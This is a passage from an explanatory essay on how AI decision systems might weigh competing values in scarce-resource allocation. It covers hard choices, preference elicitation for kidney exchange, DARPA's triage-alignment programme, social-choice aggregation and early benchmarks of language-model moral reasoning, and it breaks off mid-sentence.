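Weighted sums still never pick B after this change, but the meaning of the weights depends on the scale too. Officials might say that lives should count for 80% and villages for 20%. With the ranges in the table, one life is then worth 16 percentage points of villages. If the plans had saved between 38 and 40 people instead of between 20 and 40, the same 80:20 split would have made a life worth 160 points. Careful analysts therefore ask whether going from 20 people saved to 40 matters more than going from 10% of villages to 90%, rather than how important lives are in general.

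A formula that adds scores can also favour B if the scales are curved. The team may think the first few villages it reaches matter more than the last few, and likewise for people saved. If it takes the square root of each score before adding, B scores 0.67 with equal weights and the others score 0.5. So the example doesn't rule out writing values as a formula, but it does show that choosing the formula is itself a value judgement, which the usual discussion of weights leaves out.

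### Why some choices stay hard

All these formulas give each plan a single number and select the plan with the highest. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined a sample of papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, and found that 87% explicitly or implicitly used this approach, called utility maximisation. The main philosophical objection to it is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure them.

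Chang (2017) points out in *Hard Choices* that incommensurable things may still be easy to compare. No common unit measures both an apple pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a person's well-being. Similarly, a plan that saves 40 people and reaches 10% of the villages is better than one that saves two people and reaches 12%, and the team can know this without deciding exactly how to weigh lives saved against villages reached. Incommensurability alone is therefore a weaker objection to AI than it first appears.

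Chang is more interested in choices where each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. She argues that such options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value, but different in kind and not equal. Suppose the relief coordinator has thought hard about A and C and judges that neither is better. Then an extra boat arrives, and plan A can now save 41 people. The new plan A is better than the old one, but the coordinator may still not think it better than C. If A and C had been equally good, one more life would have made A better than C, so they can't have been equal. A weighted sum cannot reproduce this judgement. With equal weights, A and C tie at 0.5, and the 41st person raises A to 0.525 and breaks the tie.

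Some philosophers think that the coordinator simply does not know which plan is better. Chang replies that ignorance cannot explain why people hesitate over choices such as lemon sorbet or apple pie, because they are the authority on what tastes better to them. She then extends this argument to weightier choices. The extension is less secure in a flood, because the coordinator has no such authority over the value of other people's lives. Chang accepts that certainty is harder to achieve when the stakes are high.

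Chang has also argued that very different options must be comparable. The argument starts with a clearly inferior version of one option and improves it in tiny steps, none of which seems large enough to make comparison impossible. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The argument resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

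The dispute affects what a machine may do when it cannot rank two options. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that if the difficulty is uncertainty, vagueness or a complete lack of comparability, nothing about the options themselves rules out flipping a coin. In a hard choice, she thinks, the relation between the options never makes a coin flip permissible. But she treats outside reasons, such as saving time, separately, so she could still accept a lottery between patients with similar prospects because it is quick.

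Chang thinks the proper way to settle a hard choice is to commit to an option. Someone who commits to being a philosopher gains a reason to be one that did not exist before. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, compares the person choosing to an author rather than a detective, because there is no right answer to find. He writes that an algorithm could easily pick an option, but people who let it do so would give up the power to shape who they are. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, Chang called for AI systems that recognise hard choices and present them to people. She said this would be expensive and, by the interviewer's account, also thinks it requires a fundamental change to the models' architecture.

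### Could an AI system recognise a hard choice?

Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, shares the concern but objects that Chang does not say which kinds of AI she means or exactly what goes wrong. Wang argues that current AI agents cannot tell when a choice is hard (the identification problem) and could not properly settle a hard choice even if they recognised it (the resolution problem). Wang calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equal, which is broader than Chang's parity but covers the same central cases.

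The argument about identification rests on how optimisers work. An agent that maximises a weighted sum always finds either a winner or a tie. Some systems instead list the undominated, or Pareto-optimal, options, which no alternative beats on one measure without doing worse on another. All three flood plans are on that list. But such a list would also include both a plan that saves 40 people and one that saves nobody but keeps one more football pitch dry, even though choosing between them is easy. The list also does not distinguish hard choices from real ties. An agent cannot use its own uncertainty to identify hard choices either, because it may be evenly split when two options are equally good or when it lacks information.

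Wang expects this to cause practical trouble. Most plausible moral views do not assign exact weights to values, such as 50% each to fairness and efficiency, so an agent that needs exact weights cannot follow those views faithfully. People may also distrust an agent that never finds anything hard, as they would distrust a person like that. But Wang does not think every system needs the ability. People have long let ordinary software make choices without it, and a self-driving car that stopped to consult its passenger about every hard choice would be dangerous.

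A large language model can easily generate text that calls a choice hard and explains why. Wang replies that the model is imitating a decision-maker by predicting text, and that no study has shown that a model can distinguish a hard choice from a tie or from uncertainty. The lack of evidence is the better reason for caution, because if a model's warnings reliably matched the judgement of thoughtful people, a relief agency could use them whatever was happening inside the model. Wang accepts that developers could in principle train a model to make these distinctions. In practice, few people can say whether they find two options equal, unclear or incommensurable, so good training data would be scarce, and relying on a small group of experts who can would be undemocratic.

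Wang proposes to solve this with an ensemble, a set of scoring models that share the same objectives but weight them slightly differently. Each model represents one permissible weighting. If all of them favour the same option, the agent prefers it, and if they disagree, the agent treats the choice as hard. The idea comes from the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

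The proposal works quite well on plans A and C. Suppose five models give people saved a weight of 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54. Two rank C higher, two rank A higher and one ranks them equally, so the agent reports a hard choice. If plan A could save 41 people, the models would still be split, just as the coordinator was. All five would rank A higher only once it could save 44.

But all five models rank B last. The ensemble would correctly report that choosing between A and C is hard, while advising against B, the compromise that a thoughtful coordinator might choose. To fix this, the ensemble would need models that combine the scores in other ways, as well as models with different weights. Someone must also decide how widely the weights may vary. The agent would refer many more choices to people if the weights ran from 0.3 to 0.7, and very few if they ran from 0.49 to 0.51. Wang has not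 tested the ensemble and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. Still, the design suggests that developers could make a system recognise some hard choices without fundamentally changing its architecture.

### Does the system have to resolve the choice itself?

Wang illustrates the resolution problem with Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. To resolve the choice, the student had to form a preference by reconsidering what he cared about. Tossing a coin would have given him an answer but left him with no preference. Wang argues that AI agents lack the autonomy to do what the student did. Some systems can modify their own reward functions to a limited extent, but they do so under learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes.

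Wang takes this lack of autonomy as a fact about current technology, and admits that it would be hard to prove. The contrast with people is also less sharp than it seems, since nobody chooses the upbringing that forms their first aims. Wang answers that people do not usually revise their aims under a higher being's authority or for its purposes. That difference is real, but it concerns whose purposes the agent serves. A system could presumably be good at revising its aims while still serving someone else's purposes.

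In any case, the student's story fits emergencies poorly, because the student was deciding what kind of person to be, while a coordinator who chooses between A and C is deciding what happens to other people. Her own growth through deliberation is irrelevant to that choice. When Kozlovski extends the idea of authorship to public questions, such as whether to put the worst off first, he asks what "we as a society" prioritise. A region could commit to such a priority before the flood, for example by requiring any plan to reach at least 40% of remote villages. A machine could then apply the requirement without autonomy.

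Wang describes a case of this kind, in which Bertsimas and colleagues used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers. Sending livers farther gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but adds transport time and risk. For each policy, the researchers recorded deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They identified the policies for which no simulated alternative did better on one measure without doing worse on another, and left the choice among them to the policy community. Once policymakers adopt a policy, an algorithm can use it to rank the patients for every new liver.

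This approach does not help when nobody foresaw the hard choice and there is no time to ask anyone. Wang thinks designers can then either have the system pick arbitrarily or try to build one that can resolve the choice by changing its own objectives. Wang does not recommend building such a system. It might drift away from what people want and be harder to interpret, and people may want to keep some value trade-offs for themselves even if a machine could make them.

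### Trade-offs that nobody writes down

Defenders of formal methods can reply that every allocation implies a trade-off, whether or not anyone writes it down. Choosing A over C saves 20 more people but gives up 80 percentage points of villages. If there is a fixed rate of exchange between the two, a team that chooses A values a life at 4 points or more, and a team that chooses C values it at 4 points or less.

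This reply is largely right, but people can easily read too much into a choice. If the team chooses B over A, it gives up 11 lives for 36 points, which implies that a life is worth at most 3.3 points. If it chooses B over C, it gives up 44 points for 9 lives, which implies that a life is worth at least 4.9 points. No fixed rate fits both, so a team that chooses B must have some other pattern of values. As Wang notes, a choice can also come from a settled preference, an arbitrary pick or a preference formed during deliberation, and we cannot tell which from the choice alone.

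A tool can also help without choosing the best option. De Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, recommend that public agencies use three principles to discard bad options, then leave the rest to deliberation and a vote. Dominance discards any option that is worse than another on some measure and better on none. Supervaluationism discards an option if it does worse than another on every reasonable reading of a vague term such as "fairness". Maximality, from the economist Amartya Sen, keeps any option if no alternative is better, even if it is not provably the best.

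They give the example of a city that wants a system for allocating scarce public housing. It can choose a very accurate model that uses social media data, a slightly less accurate but more interpretable one that uses only data people have agreed to share, a simple points system, or its existing queue. The city drops the queue because another option dominates it. It also rules out the very accurate model because it forbids using data without consent, which leaves the interpretable model and the points system. Much of the narrowing came from this fixed limit, and the city had to decide that consent was worth a loss of accuracy.

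Fixed limits can also decide which plan is chosen in the flood. If the team requires at least 25 people saved and at least 40% of villages reached, only B qualifies. If it raises the first limit to 30 people, no plan qualifies. A limit suits a value that people refuse to trade below a certain level, but the exact number can determine whether any plan qualifies.

Analysts also often test many weights to see whether the result is robust. That is good practice, but a tool that tried thousands of evenly spread weights on the flood plans would rank A first in half the trials, C first in the other half and B first in none. A planner who saw only those totals would dismiss B, even though it beats A whenever the weight on people saved is below 0.45 and beats C whenever that weight is above 0.55. Maximality would keep B, because no single plan beats it under every weighting. Whether the planner ever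 considers B depends on how the tool summarises its tests. It would be better to show the original table when there are only three plans, but people need software to narrow a list of hundreds of liver policies.

De Fine Licht and Folland would not let the tool choose randomly among the remaining options. They draw on Herlitz and Sadek, who argue that a random choice gives the people who depend on the decision no reason they could accept. They also cite the philosopher Andreou, who warns that many random choices in a row can add up to a poor result. Some of the deliberation De Fine Licht and Folland want would have to happen before an emergency.

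### Judgement that no rulebook captures

Some philosophers think the attempt to formalise ethics is mistaken. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that nobody can codify what a good person knows. However carefully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will be plainly wrong in some cases, and a good person will see this without consulting a further rule. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy add that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. If a village is the first to call for help, that is usually a reason to send a boat there. But if it called first because it has the only working phone mast, the same fact may count against sending the boat there, since villages that cannot call may be worse off.

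Defenders of principles can answer that the underlying principle, to help those in most need, is the same in both cases, and the call is only a proxy for need. They could add an exception for villages with better phones, but the particularist will expect the list of exceptions never to end. This is a serious problem for a points table like Stanford's, where the designers must think of each exception in advance. It is much less clearly a problem for a system that learns from examples. A neural network trained on many human judgements contains no list of moral rules, and it may respond to combinations of facts that nobody could put into words. McDowell's argument leaves open whether such a system could judge as well as a good person, because he was arguing against rules that people can state and follow.

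Developers still have to write a formula for training. If it rewards the system for being fair and for being efficient, someone has weighted the two, and as Wang notes, this only moves the trade-off to an earlier stage. If it rewards the system for matching human judgements, developers need no formula for fairness, but the system depends on the examples it is given. A limited set of examples is compatible with many ways of handling a new case. *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach*, a statement from ALLEA, the federation of European academies, mentions AI's limitations in novel and morally complex situations. People also learn from limited examples and make mistakes in crises unlike any they have seen.

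A system can also learn a norm from people only if they have agreed on one. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish between uncertainty about a norm, which a system can reduce by observing people, and the lack of any agreed norm, which they think calls for deliberation among the people affected. A system trained on past rescues might learn how experienced coordinators respond to a call from the only village with a working phone. But if a region has never decided how much reaching remote villages matters compared with saving more people elsewhere, its records can't settle the question, and the system will still produce an answer based on whatever past coordinators happened to do.

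## Can a system learn priorities from people's choices?

When past records cannot establish what people in a region value, researchers can ask them. Preference elicitation means inferring what people value from the choices or judgements they make in answer to questions. Researchers usually show people pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney, and record which patient each person picks. They then fit a model by finding the weights that best reproduce those picks, and use it to rank new cases. This directly addresses SAPEA's worry that values are too abstract to formalise, because nobody has to define fairness or state a weight.

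### From a survey to a kidney match

Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and in several countries an algorithm searches for the swaps. Suppose one patient with blood type A has a type B donor, and two patients with type B each have a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so two patients get a kidney and one type B patient goes without. An algorithm that only maximises the number of transplants chooses between the type B patients arbitrarily. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested whether the algorithm could use the public's priorities to choose instead.

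The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider, health-related behaviour 53 times, general health 44 times and dependants 18 times. The researchers kept the top three and gave each two levels: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 choices.

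To these choices the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each type of patient i a score p_i and predicts that a person will choose i over j with probability

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Past cancer | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 |
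| 30 | Heavy | Past cancer | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Past cancer | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Past cancer | 0.003 |

For example, the model predicts that 60% of people would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, since 0.103/(0.103 + 0.070) = 0.60.

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the scores. It then picks, from the solutions with that many transplants, the one whose patients have the highest total score. In 20 simulations of five years each, the standard and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of pairs. The standard one treated all eight types alike, while the adapted one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all the difference was among pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, which are the hardest to match.

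The scores measure how many people agree, not how much they care. A score of 0.236 against 1 means that about 81% of people would choose the healthy 30-year-old over the one who had had cancer. As Freedman and colleagues point out, it doesn't mean that saving the healthy patient is four times as important. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, the simulated matches hardly changed, so the matches depended almost entirely on the order in which the patients were ranked.

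The size of the scores can still matter when a system chooses between groups. Suppose one solution helps the first and last patients in the table and another helps the second and third. The first solution has the higher total under the fitted scores (1.003 to 0.339), but the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced ones (1.997 to 1.993). Such cases evidently had little effect in the simulations. But a flood coordinator deciding where to send a boat chooses between groups all the time, and a survey about single patients offers little guidance on how to do that. The kidney researchers never asked people to compare different numbers of patients, so they used the scores only to break ties.

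Vincent Conitzer's *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* gives seven reasons for involving a machine in the moral part of a decision. Some decisions have to be made too fast for a person, and others are too numerous. A machine may predict consequences better, cost less, or decide better than someone who is exhausted or has a personal stake. A fixed system is easier to audit than a person, and nobody can bribe it. The last reason is that the moral choice may be hard to separate from a computation, as it is in a kidney exchange. There are far too many possible solutions for a committee to review them all, and a shortlist drawn up by a program without moral criteria may not contain a good one.

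Conitzer does not argue that these benefits outweigh the risks. Speed is the most obvious reason to automate in an emergency, but also one of the most dangerous, because nobody has time to review the decision and limit the harm. The benefit of a fixed policy is also fragile. If staff can overrule the system whenever they like, their biases return, but if they can't, its mistakes stand. Conitzer suggests perhaps letting a supermajority of human judges overrule it.

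### Would people choose the same way tomorrow?

Most such surveys ask each question once, but *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies that repeated questions. The analysis of the larger one covers 52 people, who judged 60 pairs of kidney patients per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. For three of these pairs, nearly everyone chose the same patient, and people departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time. The other three divided opinion, and people departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people always made the same choice on all six pairs.

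Haste does not seem to be the cause, because people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They wavered most when a model fitted to their answers scored the two patients almost equally. This makes elicitation harder, because close cases are also the most informative. If someone picks a patient who is better off on every count, the researcher learns nothing about how many years of life the person choosing would trade for a year on the waiting list.

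Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for millions of possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73%. This difference understates how much more people resemble themselves than strangers. A session's 60 answers are too few to pin down a rule, so even when simulated respondents followed one rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. The models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, so they probably contained less of this error. The 80% agreement for real people is still below 89%, which suggests that some of them changed how they decided.

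How a designer should treat the wavering depends on its cause. Someone who is indifferent between two patients can reasonably pick one today and the other tomorrow, and so can someone facing a hard choice in Chang's sense. Someone who answered in a bad mood would want the system to ignore that answer. The recorded choices look the same in every case. Pooling many people's answers evens out individual wavering, but one of the disputed pairs split 53% to 47% overall, so a little wavering could reverse the result. The participants also had nothing at stake, and doctors or patients might waver more or less than they did. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that policies on matters as grave as kidney allocation should not rest on surveys that never check whether answers change.

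### Reasoning that a weighted sum misses

A person who never wavers may still reason in a way that the model cannot represent. Many studies use a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each attribute a weight:

log [P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)] = β₁(a₁ − b₁) + β₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here a₁ and b₁ might be the years of life patients A and B would gain, a₂ and b₂ how many children each has, and β₁ and β₂ the weights the researcher wants to find.

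*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about such choices. Many did not reason like this. Half used thresholds or otherwise treated an attribute as more than a simple quantity. One cared whether a patient had children but gave no extra credit for a second child, because the suffering would be "enormous in both situations". Several counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when the risk of dying on dialysis becomes serious. Two thought dependants mattered only if they, or the patient, were young.

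A small example shows why the formula fails. Suppose someone prefers a patient with one child and 10 years to gain over a childless patient with 15 years to gain. The formula must then treat a child as worth more than 5 years. The same person thinks a second child adds nothing, and so prefers a patient with one child and 15 years to gain over one with two children and 10 years, which requires a child to be worth less than 5 years. No single weight on the number of children fits both choices, even though the person has been consistent.

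A researcher who knew about the threshold could record whether a patient has children instead of how many. More flexible models, such as neural networks, can find thresholds without help, but they are harder for outsiders to inspect. Researchers can also ask fewer questions by choosing each one based on earlier answers, a method called active learning. According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), how well this works again depends on the designers' assumptions about people's moral preferences.

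Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview about whether an attribute mattered. One had ruled out the hours a patient could work after the transplant, then began using them as a sign of quality of life. Such a change may be an improvement, because it came from a new reason rather than a passing mood. A survey that records only clicks would miss the reason and might capture the less considered view. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of these patterns is, and people's explanations may not match how they really decide. Still, the thresholds are simple enough that a designer could ask about them before choosing a formula.

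### Triage problems without a right answer

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, took a different approach in its In the Moment programme, which tried to make algorithms decide as particular trusted people would. Engineers normally test a system against answers that everyone accepts. According to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), the agency chose problems on which experienced people disagree, because such problems are common in battlefield triage and the usual tests do not work for them.

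The agency borrowed its solution from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree slightly about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers count a program as comparable to people if the edge it draws falls within the range of theirs. In the Moment was to do the same for decisions, by measuring how trusted people decide and checking where an algorithm's answers fall among theirs. The analogy is imperfect because medics may disagree over what they value, whereas radiologists are all looking for the same edge. An algorithm's answers could also fall within the experts' range and still reflect a bias they all share.

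*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 written triage scenarios built for the programme. Each scenario tests one of six decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies in how a person decides.

| Attribute | What a person high in it does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Sticks to the rules, even if that wastes time or effort | 3 |
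| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a predictable result, even if it is somewhat worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Keeps treating current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even if that means withholding care from some | 21 |

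Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios so that each option expresses a high or low level of the attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) uses this scenario to demonstrate an open-source tool for comparing such systems. Without special instructions, a language model treated the thief first because of the injuries. When set to high moral desert, it treated the other person first and gave "moral merit" as the reason. By the definitions in the table, high fairness would rule out that reason, so whoever sets the attributes has to decide which one takes priority.

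Hu and colleagues steered the models without retraining them. In the instructions placed before the scenario, they described the attribute and how a person high or low in it behaves. They then added weighted self-consistency, in which the model answers five times under the "high" instructions and five times under the "low" ones. If the target is high, each "high" answer counts for the option it names, and each "low" answer counts against the option it names.

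Suppose the target is high moral desert and the model leans strongly towards treating the worst injured. Under the high instructions it picks the thief three times and the other person twice, and under the low instructions it picks the thief all five times. A simple majority of the high answers would choose the thief. If each high answer adds one point and each low answer subtracts one, the thief gets 3 − 5 = −2 and the other person gets 2 − 0 = 2, so the system treats the other person. Subtracting the low answers helps cancel out the model's leaning.

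The researchers scored each system by the share of scenarios in which it picked the option labelled with the target level, averaged within each attribute and then across the six. A model unaffected by its instructions will give the same answer for both targets, so it will be right for one and wrong for the other, and its accuracies on high and low targets will add up to about 100%. Llama 2 13B, a model released in 2023, began at 49% on high targets and 51% on low ones. Instructions alone raised these to 80% and 76%, and adding weighted self-consistency raised them to 83% and 86%. Falcon 7B, another 2023 model, scored only 47% and 49% with both methods.

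These figures measure agreement with the people who wrote the labels, which is easier to achieve than agreement with a working medic on a case nobody has labelled. Ravichandran and colleagues later ran four newer models on the same test with instructions alone, and three of them scored 74% to 75% on average. The test is too small to rank those three, because protocol focus has only three scenarios, each with a high and a low target, so one different answer moves that attribute's score by 17 percentage points and the overall average by almost three.

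*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrected frequent labelling errors in the original scenarios and expanded the set to 200. On the new set, GPT-4o with ordinary self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over repeated answers, reached 89% accuracy on high targets but only 49.5% on low ones. The paper's own method, which has the model list the relevant attributes, score each option on them, drop the minor attributes and add up the remaining scores, raised accuracy on low targets to 68%. Low moral desert just means treating the thief according to medical need, and low continuing care can mean leaving a stable patient for someone who is dying. A model that follows only the high targets cannot represent the medics who hold those views, though people may be glad that it resists an instruction to be unfair.

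### Would medics hand over the decision?

*DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. Turek, who managed the programme, hoped to predict that willingness with a score for how closely the algorithm's attributes match the person's.

The evaluation team tested this on 64 military medical staff. Most were probably combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, describes a somewhat different set of attributes from the earlier one: how far each person favoured blameless patients, favoured members of their own unit, protected their own safety, and went looking for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. The team measured these attributes, then showed participants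 the decisions of AI systems that matched them well or badly, and of a baseline system with no attributes to match.

People trusted the better-matched systems more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. The result for delegation was stronger. When participants had to hand decisions to either a matched system or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. They could not keep the decision or give it to a colleague, so the result shows which AI system they preferred but not whether they wanted to use either one. DARPA's original plan had included a human triage professional as a control, which would have been a better test of willingness to delegate.

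Trust of this kind also reflects the medic's values and may not reassure the patient. A medic who favours their own unit will presumably trust a system more if it does the same. A wounded soldier from another unit has good reason to object to that system, and that reason grows stronger the more closely the system matches the medic.

In 2022, DARPA planned to follow small-unit triage with a second phase on mass-casualty events. By January 2026 that phase covered cybersecurity instead, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), a post by Kitware, one of the contractors. Kitware reports that DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions, up from 60% in the first phase. The 85% is a target unrelated to the medics' choices. The switch to cybersecurity removed the planned test of whether alignment still leads people to trust a system when casualties far outnumber medics, which is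 the programme's most relevant question for disaster response.

### Aid priorities from an invented population

*AllotNet* (Mark Nowak, 2026) applies preference elicitation to humanitarian aid, where cuts are forcing agencies to turn away more people. Official development assistance from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025. Nowak's survey, available in six languages, presents participants with 27 dilemmas in which the budget is too small to help everyone. The model is meant to learn from their choices how people weigh seven criteria.

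Instead of fitting one set of weights, AllotNet fits eight, and blends them according to what it knows about the participant, such as language, country and assigned role. The value of an option with features x is

u(x) = g₁(B₁·x) + g₂(B₂·x) + … + g₈(B₈·x) + a small correction,

where each B is a set of weights, B·x is the weighted sum of the option's features under it, and the g's are shares that add up to 1. The higher an option's value compared with the others, the more likely the model thinks the participant is to choose it. Nowak's reason for using several sets is that a single one would average different cultures together and might produce a rule that none of them holds.

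AllotNet has not yet been trained on real people's choices. The true weights behind real answers are unknown, so they can't be used to check the weights a model infers. Nowak therefore began with simulated people whose weights were known. A program created a population with hidden moral types, regional differences and biases, and generated 104 million survey responses from it. AllotNet was then trained on those responses without access to the settings used to generate them. It passed all 16 checks that Nowak had specified in advance, and ranked the seven criteria in exactly the order built into the simulation.

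This test is sensible, because nobody should rely on a model that can't recover answers its designer already knows. But it doesn't show whether the model would agree with real people. If real participants use thresholds like those in the kidney interviews and the invented participants did not, the model could pass every check and still describe real people badly. It will also have far less data from real participants than it had from invented ones. Nowak expects several thousand real comparisons for each group of participants, and plans to compare AllotNet with a statistical method better suited to small samples.

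AllotNet also includes a planner that uses the learned weights to draw up a queue of households and aid packages for a person to review. Nowak does not allow the system to reject anyone on its own, but a household at the bottom of the queue gets nothing if the money runs out first and the reviewer does not step in. The planner tries to relieve the most need per dollar, so a very poor household that is expensive to help can rank below a less needy one that is cheap to help, even though Nowak names cold cost-effectiveness as one of the dangers of putting allocation into software. The criteria will stay secret until August 2030 to avoid influencing future participants, which is reasonable for a survey but would be hard to defend in a system that ranked real households.

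### Combining many people's priorities

An agency can preserve disagreement by keeping eight sets of weights, but it needs a single ranking to allocate its one budget. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that designers cannot avoid moral philosophy by letting the public decide, because they must still choose whose views count, how to ask for them and which rule combines them. Each choice is a moral one and can change who gets help.

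The kidney survey used online workers, but Freedman and colleagues say a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and surgeons. The mix of participants matters because different groups can have different priorities. Keswani and colleagues cite a study by Krütli and colleagues in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred different policies for allocating organs. In a flood, if everyone in the region had an equal say, people in the towns could outvote people in remote villages on how much priority those villages should get.

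The wording of the question can also affect the answers. Freedman and colleagues had given age as an example of an attribute, which probably helped it reach 80 mentions. Criminal record appeared in only nine answers, but the researchers think more people might have accepted it if asked directly.

Under some combining rules, removing a losing option can change which option wins. In the flood example, plan A saves the most people, C reaches the most villages and B is the compromise. Suppose three officials rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Under a rule called the Borda count, each official gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. If a road then washes away and makes C impossible, A beats B by three votes to two, even though no official has changed their mind about A and B.

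In principle, adding or removing one type of patient could also reverse the order of two others in the kidney scores. This is because the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model. When every person judges every pair, the model ranks the options by how often people chose them, as the Borda count does.

Majority voting on each pair of plans avoids this problem but can fail to produce a ranking. If three officials rank the plans A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

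The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of this kind has some such fault. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, each of whom ranks all the options, possibly with ties. The rule must turn every possible combination of these rankings into one group ranking that is complete, so that it compares every pair, and transitive, so that if x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. Arrow's theorem states that no rule can do this and also satisfy all three of these conditions:

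- **Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x strictly above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preference between any two options always becomes the group's, whatever the others think.

The Borda count breaks the second condition. Pairwise majority voting meets all three but does not always give a transitive ranking. A designer therefore has to give up either one of the conditions or guaranteed transitivity, and the choice is partly moral. A defender of the Borda count could say that C was never irrelevant, because including it showed that two officials thought A the worst plan while nobody thought that of B. Someone who cares more about majorities will find it unacceptable that B can beat A when most officials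 prefer A.

The theorem covers only rules that must work for any combination of rankings and that use no other information, so it leaves room for some reasonable methods. If everyone places the plans on one line from saving lives to reaching villages, and likes a plan less the further it lies from their favourite on either side, majority voting among an odd number of people always gives a consistent ranking. A rule can also avoid the theorem's limits by using how strongly people feel, but then someone must decide how to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

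Baum and Slavkovik add that some decisions should perhaps not be left to the group. There may be good reason to let a doctor or a representative of the people affected block a result, even in a shared system such as a triage tool. Matching the system to one trusted medic, as In the Moment does, avoids the problem of combining rankings, but only by making that medic a dictator in Arrow's sense. Two people with the same injuries could then get different treatment depending on whose profile the unit had loaded. Someone also needs the authority to choose the profile, even if it is accurate.

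## How do language models handle dilemmas over scarce resources?

Points tables and preference surveys both require someone to decide in advance which attributes count. A large language model learns from text how people talk about fairness, need and dignity. It can discuss the dignity of people in a flood shelter before anyone has decided whether to measure it by floor space or lockable toilets. This appears to weaken SAPEA's claim that AI cannot adequately represent abstract values.

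A relief team would need a model to name the values at stake, weigh them in a way the people affected could accept, and keep the same weighting when only irrelevant details change. Researchers have tested all three abilities, mostly with dilemmas about patients. There is much stronger evidence that models can name values than that they can weigh them.

### Naming the considerations

For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with a background in moral philosophy wrote down what a good analysis of a dilemma should include. *MoReBench* contains 1,000 dilemmas and about 23,000 criteria. Each criterion makes a single point and is weighted from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential. In one dilemma, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. A language model then checked whether other models' reasoning met each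 criterion.

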